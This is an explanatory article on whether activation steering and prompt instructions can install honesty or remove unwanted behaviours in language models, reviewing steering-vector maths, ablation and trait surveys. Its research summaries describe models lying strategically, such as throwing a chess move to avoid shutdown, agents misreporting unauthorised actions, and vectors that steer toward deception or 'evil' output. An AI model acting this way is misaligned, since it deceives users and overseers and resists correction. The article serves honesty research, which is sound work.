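# Installing honesty and removing unwanted behaviour in language models by instruction and activation steering

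## What it means to remove a behaviour or install a trait

A large language model is a program that continues text. It learns to do so from an enormous body of writing, and further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions. Its habits, such as how readily it admits ignorance or flatters a user, come mostly from that training. Developers who want different habits can retrain the model, which changes its weights, the billions of numbers that hold what it has learned. Two other methods leave the weights unchanged. Developers can write an instruction into the prompt, such as "report truthfully", or they can use activation steering, also called steering, which changes the intermediate numbers from which the model computes its next word while it runs.

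Instruction and steering can both make an unwanted behaviour rarer. It is harder to tell whether they can also give a model a good trait it lacks, especially honesty, partly because people mean several different things by "honesty" and by "giving a model a trait".

### Activations and steering vectors

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, it computes a long list of numbers and passes the list up through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta that recurs in this literature, has 80 layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model turns the activation into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. Changing an activation partway up the stack therefore changes everything the model computes from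 it.

A list of numbers is also a point in space, and steering relies on the observation that many concepts correspond to directions in that space. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the idea to Word2vec, an early system that turned words into lists of numbers. In Word2vec, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" was close to "queen".

To find a direction for honesty, researchers need examples that differ in honesty and in as little else as possible. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, used 50 scenarios. In each, a system prompt (standing instructions given before the user's first message) assigns the model a role and describes a specific failure in an earlier session, such as missing a security hole in a code review. The user harmed by the failure then asks about it.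 The system prompt has two versions, which differ only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. The model's own answers under the two versions serve as the honest and dishonest examples.

The usual recipe records the activations at one layer, averages them over the tokens of each answer, averages again over each group of answers, and subtracts:

v = mean(with the trait) − mean(without the trait)

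Whatever the two groups share cancels out. Any other difference between them stays in, so if the honest answers all ran longer than the dishonest ones, v would be partly a direction for length. That is why the matched wording matters. Steering then adds a multiple of v to the activation h as the model generates text:

h' = h + a·v

The number a is the coefficient. A positive coefficient pushes towards the trait and a negative one pushes away from it.

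Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but this example uses two. Suppose two honest answers have activations (4, 5) and (6, 7), and two dishonest ones have (1, 3) and (3, 1). The means are (5, 6) and (2, 2), so v = (3, 4), which has length 5. A new token with h = (1, 2) has a projection, meaning its distance along v, of (1×3 + 2×4)/5 = 2.2. This is close to the dishonest mean's projection of 2.8 and well below the honest mean's 7.8. With a = 1, the activation moves to (4, 6) and its projection rises to 7.2, within the range of the honest examples. With a = −1, the activation moves to (−2, −2) and its projection falls to −2.8, lower than either dishonest example's. With a = 2.5, the projection reaches 14.7, far higher than any example's.

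Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, proved that adding this difference of means to the "without" activations brings them closer to their "with" counterparts, in average squared distance, than adding any other single vector. This holds only on average, so the shift can still be unhelpful for a particular answer. Herbster and colleagues instead take their direction from a classifier that separates the two groups, though they report that it points almost the same way as the difference of means.

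The formula leaves a good deal to trial and error. *VSPO* (2026), a paper on steering vectors in training, warns that results can depend heavily on how one builds the vector, at which layer one adds it and how strongly. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, found an odd case of this in Llama-3.1-70B. Vectors from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written a word of its answer, changed deceptive behaviour more than vectors from the answer itself. Yet a classifier looking for uninstructed deception at that same token was right 53% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. So a good place to change a behaviour can be a poor place to detect it. Strength has a ceiling too: coefficients above 1 made Luikham's model less coherent. (Coefficients do not compare across studies, because each scales its vectors differently.)

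### From truthfulness to persona vectors

Several groups developed steering for language models in 2023. One early method, inference-time intervention, identified attention heads (components inside a layer) whose activations separated true statements from false ones, and shifted those activations towards the true side while the model wrote. *Steering* (Loftus, Gandikota and Troitskii, 2024) reports that this method raised the model Alpaca's rate of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A 2023 post, *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering*, built a vector from examples of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and found that it also raised or lowered TruthfulQA scores.

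In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits that can be extracted automatically. According to Lambert, a strong language model takes a trait's name and a short description and writes pairs of system prompts, one meant to bring out the trait and one to suppress it. The target model answers under both, and the difference between its mean activations gives a vector at each layer. Researchers keep the vector from the layer where steering works best. Lambert writes that steering with an "evil" vector makes the model's advice slightly less ethical at a coefficient of 0.5, leads it to suggest manipulation and deception at 1.5, and makes it produce extreme content with apparent enthusiasm at 2.5.

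The recipe works only if the model will act out the trait when told to. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, could not build an "evil" vector for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in the ordinary way because the model refused to write the evil examples. They had to take the vector from a version already fine-tuned to be amoral. The same requirement applies to good traits, since a vector can only point towards behaviour that the model can produce on request.

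### Honesty, accuracy and hallucination

TruthfulQA measures whether answers are true, which is not quite the same as whether they are honest. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MASK Benchmark* that many supposed tests of honesty measure accuracy instead. They define a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes, made so that the listener will take it as true, whereas inaccuracy is a fault in the belief itself. Whether a machine can have beliefs is open to dispute, so they use a working definition in which a model believes whatever it answers consistently when nobody is pressing it to say otherwise. The benchmark compares those answers with what the model asserts under pressure.

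Three cases show how far the notions come apart:

- **Honestly wrong.** A model answers every neutral question as though the Great Wall of China served mainly symbolic purposes, and tells a student so. The claim is false, but the model has reported what it represents as true. It is honest and inaccurate.
- **Lying.** Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, give a chess position and two candidate moves. Under neutral instructions the model picks the move that forces mate. Told that too high a rating will mean permanent shutdown, it picks the other move, and sticks with it when asked to reconsider. Its chess knowledge is fine, and its answer misrepresents it.
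- **Hallucinating.** Asked for a source, a model supplies a plausible title, author and year for an article that does not exist. It need not hold any contrary belief about the article, so this is invented content and not necessarily a lie.

Removing one unwanted behaviour can leave others unchanged. A model that learns to decline whenever it lacks a source will invent fewer citations, but it may still deliberately fail a chess problem to avoid shutdown. Results on hallucination therefore do not automatically count as results on honesty.

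In practice, dishonesty is hard to separate from other behaviour. Hopkins and colleagues first flagged answers that contradicted a model's neutral ones, then had a second model review them given the full facts, which changed about a quarter of the labels. Some contradictions were random variation, and others came from role-play. A model speaking as a company's press officer may be playing a part, or may in effect hold different beliefs while playing it. Studies also disagree about whether omissions are dishonest. Ren and colleagues count only explicit falsehoods, while Herbster and colleagues also count leaving out the failure, so the same intervention could look better under one definition than the other.

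### Three meanings of installing honesty

Installing honesty can mean making a model more honest in ordinary conversation, where nobody has asked it to lie and nothing rewards lying. It can also mean restoring honesty when something pushes the model to lie, or giving the model a disposition to be honest that remains after the intervention stops.

Honesty in an ordinary conversation is hard to raise much because the model already scores near the top of the scale. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, a plain-language account of the work by Herbster and colleagues, reports honesty scores for Llama-3.3-70B from 0 to 100, judged by another language model. When the system prompt asks for a truthful report, the model scores about 93. A method can add at most about seven points, so a small gain would be poor evidence that the method is weak.

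Restoring honesty leaves far more room for improvement, because the same model scores about 23 when instructed to deflect. Herbster and colleagues say that steering restores alignment if the steered model, still under the malicious prompt, scores about as well as it does under the honest prompt and loses little coherence. A game that rewards lying can also push a model towards dishonesty, as can earlier fine-tuning that taught it to conceal something.

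Steering at run time cannot give a model a lasting disposition. The vector acts only while someone keeps adding it, and it leaves the weights unchanged. Once the steering stops, the old behaviour returns, apart from any influence of steered text still in the conversation. An instruction likewise works only while it remains in the prompt. To make a trait last, developers have to change the weights. *Representation Tuning*, a course project from June 2024, first made Llama-2-13b-chat more or less honest by adding vectors during generation, then fine-tuned the model so that its activations lined up with those vectors without the vectors being added. Companies that shape an assistant's personality also do it by changing the weights. Lambert calls this character training, and cites findings that it holds up better than prompting and outperforms steering.

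Researchers do not always use separate terms for these aims. Marks and Nanda (2026) use "honesty elicitation" for any change to prompts or weights that makes a model answer truthfully. The term therefore covers both instructions, which apply only within a conversation, and training, whose effects persist across conversations.

### The supposed asymmetry

The claim at issue is that instruction and steering remove bad behaviours more dependably than they install good traits. The arithmetic of steering gives no reason to expect this difference. Im and Li reason that if adding a vector moves a model towards a behaviour, subtracting it should do the opposite. For honesty, subtracting dishonesty and adding honesty are the same operation, because swapping the labels on the two groups of examples only changes the sign of v. Any asymmetry must therefore come from the model, its starting point, or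 what the tester counts as success.

Birardi and Paulo (2025) titled an appendix to *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* "Suppression Is Easy; Steering Is Hard". They studied factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model says Austin. They damped the internal features behind such an answer and amplified those behind another state's capital. At standard settings, the old answer disappeared in 92.8% of swaps between US states, but the wanted one appeared in only 31.4%. Intervening on random sets of features, matched in number and layer, removed the old answer almost as often, in 83.4% of cases, but produced the wanted one in only 4.6%. Tuning the intervention for each pair of states raised the success rate to 72.8%, so the gap was partly due to the settings.

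Honesty, though, is much less specific than the name of a capital city, which is one exact answer among many. Some evidence also points the other way. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026), amplifying useful units inside LLaMA2-7B-Chat worked better than damping unhelpful ones on all three tests of common-sense reasoning. On one of them, COPA, amplifying raised the score from 70.8 to 82.8, while damping raised it only to 71.6. On another test, the two methods scored nearly the same.

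A better test is to add and subtract a vector for the same trait in the same model, as Luikham did with deception. On the prompts that gave the model a reason to deceive without telling it to, the judge scored outright fabrication at 6.2 out of 100 before steering. Subtracting a deception vector lowered the score to 1.3, and adding it raised the score to 84.8. Adding moved the score sixteen times as far, but subtracting could lower it by at most 6.2 points. As a share of the largest possible change in each direction, the effects were nearly equal, at 79% for subtracting and 84% for adding. For omission, the withholding of relevant facts, the score started at 49.7, fell to 17.4 with subtraction and rose to 75.5 with addition. Subtracting was modestly more effective here, achieving 65% of the possible change compared with 51% for adding.

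Removal results need to be corrected for damage to the model as well as for headroom. In the few scenarios where Luikham's model fabricated before steering, subtracting the best vector made 97% of the answers honest, while random vectors of the same strength made 35% honest. So a good part of any removal may not require a vector specific to the trait, since almost any disturbance can stop a model from lying. In the extreme case, a model that produces only gibberish no longer flatters or deceives, so careful studies score coherence separately. Damage is less likely to look like a successful installation, because a broken model does not start volunteering its mistakes.

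It would support the asymmetry if removal still worked better than installation after both corrections, or if good traits faded in unfamiliar situations where removals held. Equal shares in both directions would count against it, as would honesty that holds in settings unlike the examples used to build the vector. Experiments that only add a vector cannot test the asymmetry. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that steering raised hallucination scores by more than 60 points over prompting, which shows that a bad trait is easy to install but not whether it is easy to remove.

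## Theoretical reasons why removing and installing could differ

If the dishonesty vector is just the honesty vector v reversed, subtracting dishonesty is the same operation as adding honesty: h − a·(−v) = h + a·v, where h is the activation and a is the steering strength. The later layers then receive identical numbers, so the model writes the same text, apart from randomness in sampling tokens, and removing and installing cannot differ.

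This same-edit argument is correct, but installing and removing could still differ in other ways. Adding v might raise honesty by more or less than subtracting v lowers it. Researchers often remove a behaviour by ablation, which deletes the activation's component along a direction and is a different edit from subtraction. The argument also holds only if the two groups of examples are true opposites, and they may not be.

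Im and Li tested adding and subtracting the same vector on seven behaviours, using multiple-choice questions and a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. On average, the answer that displays the behaviour had a probability of 71% after addition and 23% after subtraction, so subtraction ended slightly closer to 0% than addition did to 100%. For refusal and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), addition ended 12 and 14 points below 100%, while subtraction ended 23 and 24 points above 0%. The model's starting point may explain this, since developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests.

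### Headroom

A good trait that starts at 92 out of 100 can gain only 8 points, and a bad trait that starts at 3 can fall by only 3. Large effects are therefore expected from whichever edit has room to change the score, which is not always removal. When researchers compare removing a common bad behaviour with installing a good trait that is already common, removal falsely appears to work better in general.

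Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, proved a theorem that gives headroom a precise form. They score behaviour as B, the probability of a good answer minus the probability of a bad one, so B runs from −1 to +1. If B₀ is the score before steering, then steering with coefficient a gives

B(a) ≥ tanh(Δλa/2 + arctanh B₀)

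The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that flattens out at −1 and +1. The number λ is how far the final layer's activation moves per unit of coefficient, and Δ is how well that movement separates good answers from bad ones. (The main text omits the division by 2 that appears in the proof.) The theorem assumes that the movement grows in proportion to the coefficient, which Wolf and colleagues expect only for small coefficients, and that it favours every good answer over every bad one by at least the margin Δ.

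In terms of odds, the formula is simpler: steering multiplies the odds of a good answer by at least e^(Δλa). Suppose that a certain push multiplies the odds by exactly ten and the reverse push divides them by ten. The effect in percentage points then depends heavily on the start:

| Rate before steering | Odds multiplied by ten | Odds divided by ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 23% | 75% | 3% |
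| 50% | 91% | 9% |
| 92% | 99% | 53% |

The same push raises a trait at 23% by 52 points, a trait at 92% by 7 points, and a trait at 1% by 8 points. A small gain can therefore mean that the trait started near 100% or near 0%.

Whether an asymmetry exists can depend on the choice of scale. The fabrication scores that Luikham reported moved about equally in both directions when measured as a share of the possible change. But if we treat the scores as probabilities, subtracting the vector divided the odds of fabrication by 5, while adding it multiplied them by 84. A judge's score is not really a probability, so neither scale is clearly right.

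Adding a trait that is already present can also weaken it. On questions where the unsteered model already favoured the answer that showed the behaviour, Im and Li found that adding the mean-difference vector lowered that answer's probability for all seven behaviours, by 7 to 53 points. The vector runs from the mean activation of examples without the behaviour to the mean of examples with it, so adding it to an activation already at the second mean pushes the activation past that mean.

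### The cost of a stronger push

A larger coefficient can make up for a low starting point, but it damages other abilities. Wolf and colleagues analysed this cost in a second theorem, about questions unrelated to the steered trait. They assume that on such questions the vector shifts the scores of the likeliest answers at random, with no preference for the correct one. If P₀ is the probability of a correct answer before steering, then after steering

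P(correct) ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀)·c·(1 + k·a²))

Here k grows with the size of the random shifts, and c is a constant below 1 that makes the bound somewhat loose. The bound holds with probability 1 − 2/T, where T is the number of likely tokens, or 80% of the time with ten such tokens. Near zero, the loss grows with the square of the coefficient, while the gain in the trait grows roughly in proportion to it, so small pushes cause little loss relative to the gain.

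Because the formula contains a², subtracting a vector causes as much loss as adding it. The loss depends on how far the odds of the behaviour must change. Cutting a bad behaviour from 50% to 5% requires dividing its odds by 19. Raising a good trait from 5% to 95% requires multiplying its odds by 361, which is 19 squared, so it takes twice the coefficient and, for small coefficients, causes about four times the loss. Cutting a behaviour from 95% to 5% would cause the same loss as raising one from 5% to 95%.

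Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B, but did not test honesty. They steered the raw pretrained model to be less harmful and less racist, and the chat version to be more harmful and more racist. All four curves had roughly the predicted S shape, which suggests that good and bad behaviours respond to steering in the same way when each starts low. A steering coefficient of 2.5 was enough to change the sign of the behaviour score, and modestly reduced performance on exam questions in subjects such as law and genetics. The constants fit less well, since the curves implied a Δλ between 0.5 and 3, whereas direct measurement gave 0.1 to 0.4.

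Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, found similar curves by a different method. They analysed a simplified model in which each concept is a separate set of words. As the steering coefficient increases, the steered concept becomes more likely along an S-shaped curve, and the model's error in predicting ordinary text rises with the square of the coefficient. The error has no linear term, so even slight steering in either direction makes predictions worse. They found both patterns in most of their tests on eleven real language models. The simplification suits a topic such as medicine better than honesty, because honesty doesn't correspond to a fixed set of words.

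They also proved that at extreme steering strengths the output stops depending on the prompt, because transformers rescale activations before using them and a huge steering vector drowns out everything else. This undercuts Wolf and colleagues' suggestion that a large enough vector can guarantee an aligned answer, since the final activation cannot keep moving in proportion to the coefficient. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered towards "lying" at a coefficient of 200, the likeliest next words included "absurd", "thieves" and "truth". A model stuck on such words would pass a test of whether a behaviour had been removed but fail a test of whether one had been installed.

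### Deleting a direction and adding along it

Ablation avoids the choice of strength. If u is the steering vector scaled to length 1, the ablated activation is

h' = h − (h·u)u

Subtracting (h·u)u from an activation h, where u is a unit vector, always leaves a projection of zero onto u. Adding a fixed multiple of u shifts every activation by the same amount, which someone has to choose.

Take the two-dimensional example in which v = (3, 4), dishonest activations have a mean projection of 2.8 and honest ones a mean of 7.8. Here u = (0.6, 0.8). The token at (1, 2) has a projection of 2.2, and ablation moves it to (−0.32, 0.24). A token at (6, 7) has a projection of 9.2. The table gives both projections after each edit:

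| Edit | Token starting at 2.2 | Token starting at 9.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add v once | 7.2 | 14.2 |
| Subtract v once | −2.8 | 4.2 |
| Ablate | 0 | 0 |
| Set to the honest mean | 7.8 | 7.8 |

Ablation makes the two tokens equal along u, while addition leaves them as far apart as before. But ablation sets the projection to zero, which has no special meaning in this example. Both groups have positive projections, so ablation pushes tokens beyond the dishonest mean, away from honesty. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, make this objection to ablation in general, because the usual level of a behaviour in a network is rarely zero. They replace the projection with the average projection of examples without the trait, then add a chosen multiple of v. A multiple of 0 gives that average, and a multiple of 1 gives the average for examples with the trait.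 In one model, plain ablation produced gibberish and the corrected edit produced readable text.

In measurements from a real model, by contrast, zero lies about midway between the honest and dishonest means. *Four Bridges* (2026), a study of deception in a multi-agent game, used an honesty direction that Herbster and colleagues had extracted from Qwen3.6-27B. At layer 32, the paper reports a mean projection of 2.62 for honest examples and −2.76 for dishonest ones, with the boundary between the groups almost exactly at zero. Ablating the direction would move an average dishonest activation about halfway to the honest mean, into a gap between −1.34 and 1.30 where no training example lay. It would also move honest activations to the same point, erasing the signal that separates the groups without supplying the honest one.

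*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes adding a direction from ablating it in causal terms. Addition tests whether the direction is sufficient to produce a behaviour, and ablation gives evidence about whether it is necessary. A direction can meet one condition without the other, just as removing oxygen puts out a fire even though adding oxygen does not start one.

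The edits also affect an activation's length differently. Ablation never lengthens an activation, whereas adding v to (1, 2) increases its length from 2.2 to 7.2. A LessWrong post, *a geometric account of activation steering through angle*, argues that researchers should therefore set the angle and the length separately instead of using one coefficient. Unusual lengths may harm a model for reasons unrelated to honesty, and ablation cannot cause that harm by making activations too long.

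### When honesty and dishonesty are not opposites

The same-edit argument fails if researchers build an honesty vector and a deception vector from different comparisons. Suppose ordinary text has a mean activation of (0, 0), honest text (3, 1) and deceptive text (1, −3). Subtracting the mean for ordinary text gives an honesty vector of (3, 1) and a deception vector of (1, −3), which are at right angles. Subtracting the deception vector from an activation therefore does not move it along the honesty direction.

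Deception may not be a single direction. Luikham compared the vector for deception on instruction with the vector for deception that the model chose unprompted. Their cosine (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was about 0.5 for fabrication and 0.4 for omission when measured over the answer. It was close to zero at the last token of the prompt, where the most effective steering vectors came from. Under instructions to fabricate, the model scored 92.8 for fabrication. Subtracting the vector for instructed deception cut this to 6.9, while subtracting the one for unprompted deception cut it only to 37.8. If honesty means avoiding every kind of deception, removing one kind is easier than installing honesty.

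A direction that predicts lying can also be useless for reducing it, even when steering towards honesty helps. *The Agent Knew* (2026), a study of AI agents that take unauthorised actions and then misreport them, found that the direction that best predicted a false report was almost exactly at right angles to the honesty direction. Steering along the predictive direction either failed to reduce lies or badly degraded the reports. Steering along the honesty direction cut the rate of false reports from 67% to 45%, with 30 reports improving and 11 getting worse.

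In *Rift* (2026), a deception direction in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B separated lies from honest answers well, but adding it did not produce coherent lies, and subtracting it restored the truth in none of eight attempts. A failure to install honesty is weak evidence that installing and removing differ unless the same vector has an effect with the opposite sign.

### Honesty as a chain of steps

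Installing a trait may require every step of a process to work, whereas removing one may only require disrupting a single step. To tell a user about its own mistake, for example, a model has to retrieve what happened, choose to report it and include everything important. If it fails at any step, it doesn't give an honest report. A bad behaviour may also depend on several steps, but disrupting any of them is enough to stop it.

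Birardi and Paulo explain their results on factual recall by saying that suppressing an answer only requires an intervention that covers enough of the mechanism behind it, whereas producing a chosen answer requires features that represent that answer and make it more likely than any alternative. When they moved from US states to books, products and paintings, random features suppressed the old answer in 74% to 88% of cases, more often than the carefully chosen features did, but almost never produced the new answer.

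How far this applies to honesty depends on which step is weak. Suppose a model retrieves the facts 95% of the time, reports them in 30% of those cases, and gives a complete account in 90% of those reports. It then gives a complete account 26% of the time overall. A vector that raises only the reporting rate to 95% brings the total to 81%. If the model instead retrieves the facts 30% of the time and already reports them in 95% of those cases, the total is again 26%, but raising the reporting rate to 100% increases it only to 27%. A vector that changes only the reporting rate can therefore help a lot when a model retrieves the facts but withholds them, and very little when it lacks the information.

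A bigger weakness of the argument is that lying also depends on a chain of steps. A liar has to know the truth, have a reason to hide it and find a plausible substitute that fits the rest of the conversation. Breaking that chain may leave the model saying what it would have said by default, which for many models is the truth. This may be why even random vectors made some fabricated answers honest in Luikham's test.

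Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, found a similar pattern in dilemmas where being honest has a downside. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and the user would lose a raise by correcting the mistake. When models had to choose immediately, they favoured the honest option about 80% of the time. Rewording the dilemma, sampling a new answer or adding slight random noise to the activations flipped dishonest choices to honest ones much more often than the reverse. Yuan and colleagues infer that dishonest answers occupy smaller and less stable regions of activation space.

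Base rates could explain part of this. If every answer were an independent draw with an 80% chance of honesty, a fresh draw would flip 80% of the dishonest answers and only 20% of the honest ones, without any special geometry. The sentence-by-sentence analysis is less open to this objection because it used equal numbers of cases that switched in each direction, and the models still held the dishonest position for shorter stretches as they reasoned. But choosing between two options is easier than volunteering a complete account. The chain argument therefore looks weak when the model only has to pick the honest option, but stronger when it has to give a complete account.

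### Directions that do not act linearly

All of this assumes that adding more of a vector produces more of the same trait, but Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, built a vector for which this is false. He trained it by gradient descent, which adjusts a vector's numbers little by little to make the wanted responses more likely, rather than by averaging examples. At each of four coefficients, the vector steered a model towards a different task and not the other three. One of the tasks was writing with negative sentiment. In a second experiment, he trained two vectors that each steered towards their own task, and adding them together steered the model towards an unrelated third task.

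If doubling a vector can change which behaviour appears, reversing it need not produce the opposite behaviour. One objection is that Hewitt searched for strange vectors, and that differences of means may behave more predictably. He replies that averages of activations are odd too, that vectors from gradient descent steer better, and that anyone who relies on "naturalness" should define it. His experiments show that doubling a vector can change the behaviour, but not how often this happens with ordinary honesty vectors. He accepts that some directions may act linearly in some contexts.

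The effects of less contrived vectors also depend on context. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) took a preference vector from a model in its ordinary assistant role and applied it while the model played other characters. The vector appeared to make an evil character more evil and a contrarian more contrarian. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that effects vary from input to input and warned that it may be difficult to steer models towards behaviour they do not normally produce. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* attributes some of the variation to the examples used to build the vector. Steering worked better when the differences between paired examples pointed in the same direction and the two groups were well separated. A trait whose examples have little in common would therefore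 be harder to strengthen or weaken by steering.

A similar difference appears in robot control, with vectors that change a model's weights instead of its activations. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026) reports that subtracting a task's vector cut success on that task to 0%, while adding the same vector left success at 50%. But adding a single vector to the base model gave 95% success, so the result depended on the starting model as well as the vector's sign.

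### Many vectors with the same effect

A vector that makes a model more honest may not be the direction the model uses for honesty. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) proves a limited version of this. Adding a steering vector v at a small strength a shifts the model's output scores by approximately a·Jv, where the matrix J records how sensitive each score is to each number in the activation. If moving the activation along some direction w doesn't change the scores, so that Jw = 0, then v and v + w have the same effect, to this approximation. Infinitely many vectors that point in different directions from v therefore can't be distinguished from it by their outputs.

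The proof covers only this linear approximation, and it assumes that some directions have no effect. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so a direction that has no effect on one prompt may matter on another. Venkatesh and Kurapath tested five traits, including truthfulness, in two small models. Adding random directions at right angles to the truthfulness vector changed the measured trait by only about 0.09 standard deviations. For sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, vectors from two extraction methods pointed in largely opposite directions yet had nearly equal effects, which may mean that neither had much effect. The truthfulness scores came from a general text classifier, which cannot check whether a statement is true.

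Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* supports the broader point with a different kind of test. It compared steering vectors for 950 concepts with the features that a sparse autoencoder (a tool that breaks activations into simpler parts) had found in Gemma-2-2B. The matching feature was among a vector's top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases.

Non-identifiability does not by itself create an asymmetry between adding and subtracting. If v and v + w have the same effect when added, then under the approximation they also have the same effect when subtracted. But they can have different effects when ablated. For example, if a model uses only the first number of each activation, adding (3, 0) has the same effect as adding (3, 4). But ablating (2, 6) along (3, 0) changes the first number from 2 to 0, whereas ablating it along (3, 4) changes it to −1.6. A vector that researchers have tested only by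 adding it may therefore behave unexpectedly when they ablate along it to remove a behaviour.

### What each explanation predicts

If headroom explains the asymmetry between installing and removing traits, the asymmetry should disappear when both traits have the same room to change. A good trait at 20% should rise about as readily as a bad one at 80% falls, and a bad trait at 2% should look almost impossible to reduce. This can be tested with surveys of many traits, including one that maps 53, where they report scores from before steering. The theorems on steering's side effects also imply that large shifts should damage other abilities more than small ones, in either direction.

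If the difference comes from using ablation to remove behaviour and addition to install it, removal would look more dependable than installation, but the gap should shrink once researchers use addition for both or set the projection to a known average for both. If honesty and the various kinds of deception have separate directions, subtracting a fabrication vector should leave the model's omissions largely unchanged, and adding an honesty vector should produce different text from subtracting a deception vector.

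The chain argument predicts large gains in models that know the truth and conceal it, small gains in models that do not know it, and partial confessions in models between the two. It also predicts that a vector can change how a model talks about a trait without changing what the model does. A game that measures altruism by the model's choices could detect this. If honesty is instead the stable default, random vectors should restore much of it, so an honesty vector must clearly outperform them before the improvement can be attributed to it.

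Nonlinear effects would make the effect of steering reverse as the coefficient increases, or make a coefficient that works on one set of prompts backfire on another. If steering vectors are non-identifiable, two vectors that score equally well on the test prompts could have quite different effects on honesty in an unfamiliar situation.

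## Surveys of which traits steering can raise

Steering many traits by the same procedure can help show whether good traits are hard to steer or simply start too high to rise much. Zeng and colleagues ran the broadest survey of this kind so far, with 53 traits from research on therapy, personality, teaching and AI agents (models that carry out tasks, often with tools).

### The 53-trait map

The traits fall into four groups. The 17 clinician traits describe ways of talking to a patient, such as empathy and premature reassurance. The 19 generic traits include sarcasm, hallucination and conscientiousness. Eight traits, such as patience and playfulness, describe a teacher of young children, and nine, such as resourcefulness, describe an agent. For each trait, Zeng and colleagues wrote 40 questions that give the model a chance to show it. In one test of patience, a confused child asks whether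 30 is bigger than 13.

They built a persona vector for each trait in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They then added the vector at one layer at a time, with coefficients of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5. The judge, which was gpt-oss-20b itself, scored from 0 to 100 how strongly each answer showed the trait. A trait's baseline is its average score at a coefficient of 0. Its gain is the score at 2.5 minus the score at 0, averaged over the layers. These two numbers determine its label:

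| Label | Baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 70 or more | 10 or less |
| Steerable | below 70 | 10 or more |
| Intractable | below 70 | 10 or less |

A trait also counts as intractable if the usual recipe cannot produce a vector for it.

All nine agentic traits were natural in both models, and steering barely changed them. Generic traits moved much more, especially in Qwen3-8B:

| Group | Qwen3-8B: natural / steerable / intractable | Mean gain | gpt-oss-20b: natural / steerable / intractable | Mean gain |
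|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 6 / 10 / 1 | 18.39 | 6 / 10 / 1 | 11.56 |
| Generic | 3 / 16 / 0 | 21.36 | 7 / 7 / 4 | 11.30 |
| Teaching | 6 / 2 / 0 | 8.09 | 7 / 1 / 0 | 3.66 |
| Agentic | 9 / 0 / 0 | 3.78 | 9 / 0 / 0 | 2.42 |

(The generic counts for gpt-oss-20b leave out "evil", for which the model would not write examples.)

In Qwen3-8B, the traits that steering raised most included hyperbole (42.3 points), impoliteness (40.8) and hallucination (38.6). In gpt-oss-20b, they included hyperbole (45.5), playfulness (39.8) and sycophancy (32.7). Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering mostly amplifies exaggerated and undesirable styles, which training has kept out of the model's default behaviour.

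They also asked a psychologist who had not seen the results which of the 17 clinician traits were desirable. The psychologist chose seven. Six of these were natural in both models, and none of the ten undesirable traits was. The seventh was an exploratory stance (a habit of asking open questions), which the psychologist considered desirable only in moderation. This is one person's opinion, but it suggests that training had already installed most of the traits a clinician would want.

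### Why traits that are already present barely move

The same match makes the survey a poor test of whether steering can install good traits, because most of the good traits had little room to rise. The result follows partly from how the labels are defined, since a trait that starts at 90 or more cannot gain more than 10 points and so must be labelled natural.

Zeng and colleagues found that a quick test of the unsteered model gave the same label as the full procedure for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b. The label "natural" therefore mostly describes the model before steering, and steering might still produce the trait in a model that lacked it.

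The survey includes a few good traits that start low, which make a better test. Playfulness was steerable in both models, and in gpt-oss-20b it gained more than sycophancy did. In Qwen3-8B, only three generic traits were natural and none was intractable, so at least four of the seven that most people would welcome (humour, optimism, charisma, openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness) must have been steerable.

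Steering raised optimism in gpt-oss-20b by 10.3 points from an already high baseline of 76.0, covering 43% of the distance to 100. Hyperbole, which gained the most points in that model, covered at least 45.5% of its distance to 100. By this measure, optimism, a welcome trait, may have been about as easy to raise as hyperbole. But optimism and playfulness are largely matters of tone. A model can sound more optimistic without changing any factual claim, whereas a dishonest model has to change what it asserts to become honest.

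In the survey, steering gpt-oss-20b towards humour lowered its humour score by 27.4 points, and steering it towards empathy lowered its empathy score by 8.4. A high baseline would limit how far these scores could rise, but it doesn't explain why they fell. The vectors may have pushed activations past the range of the examples, as Im and Li found with traits that a model already showed, or the strongest steering may have damaged the text.

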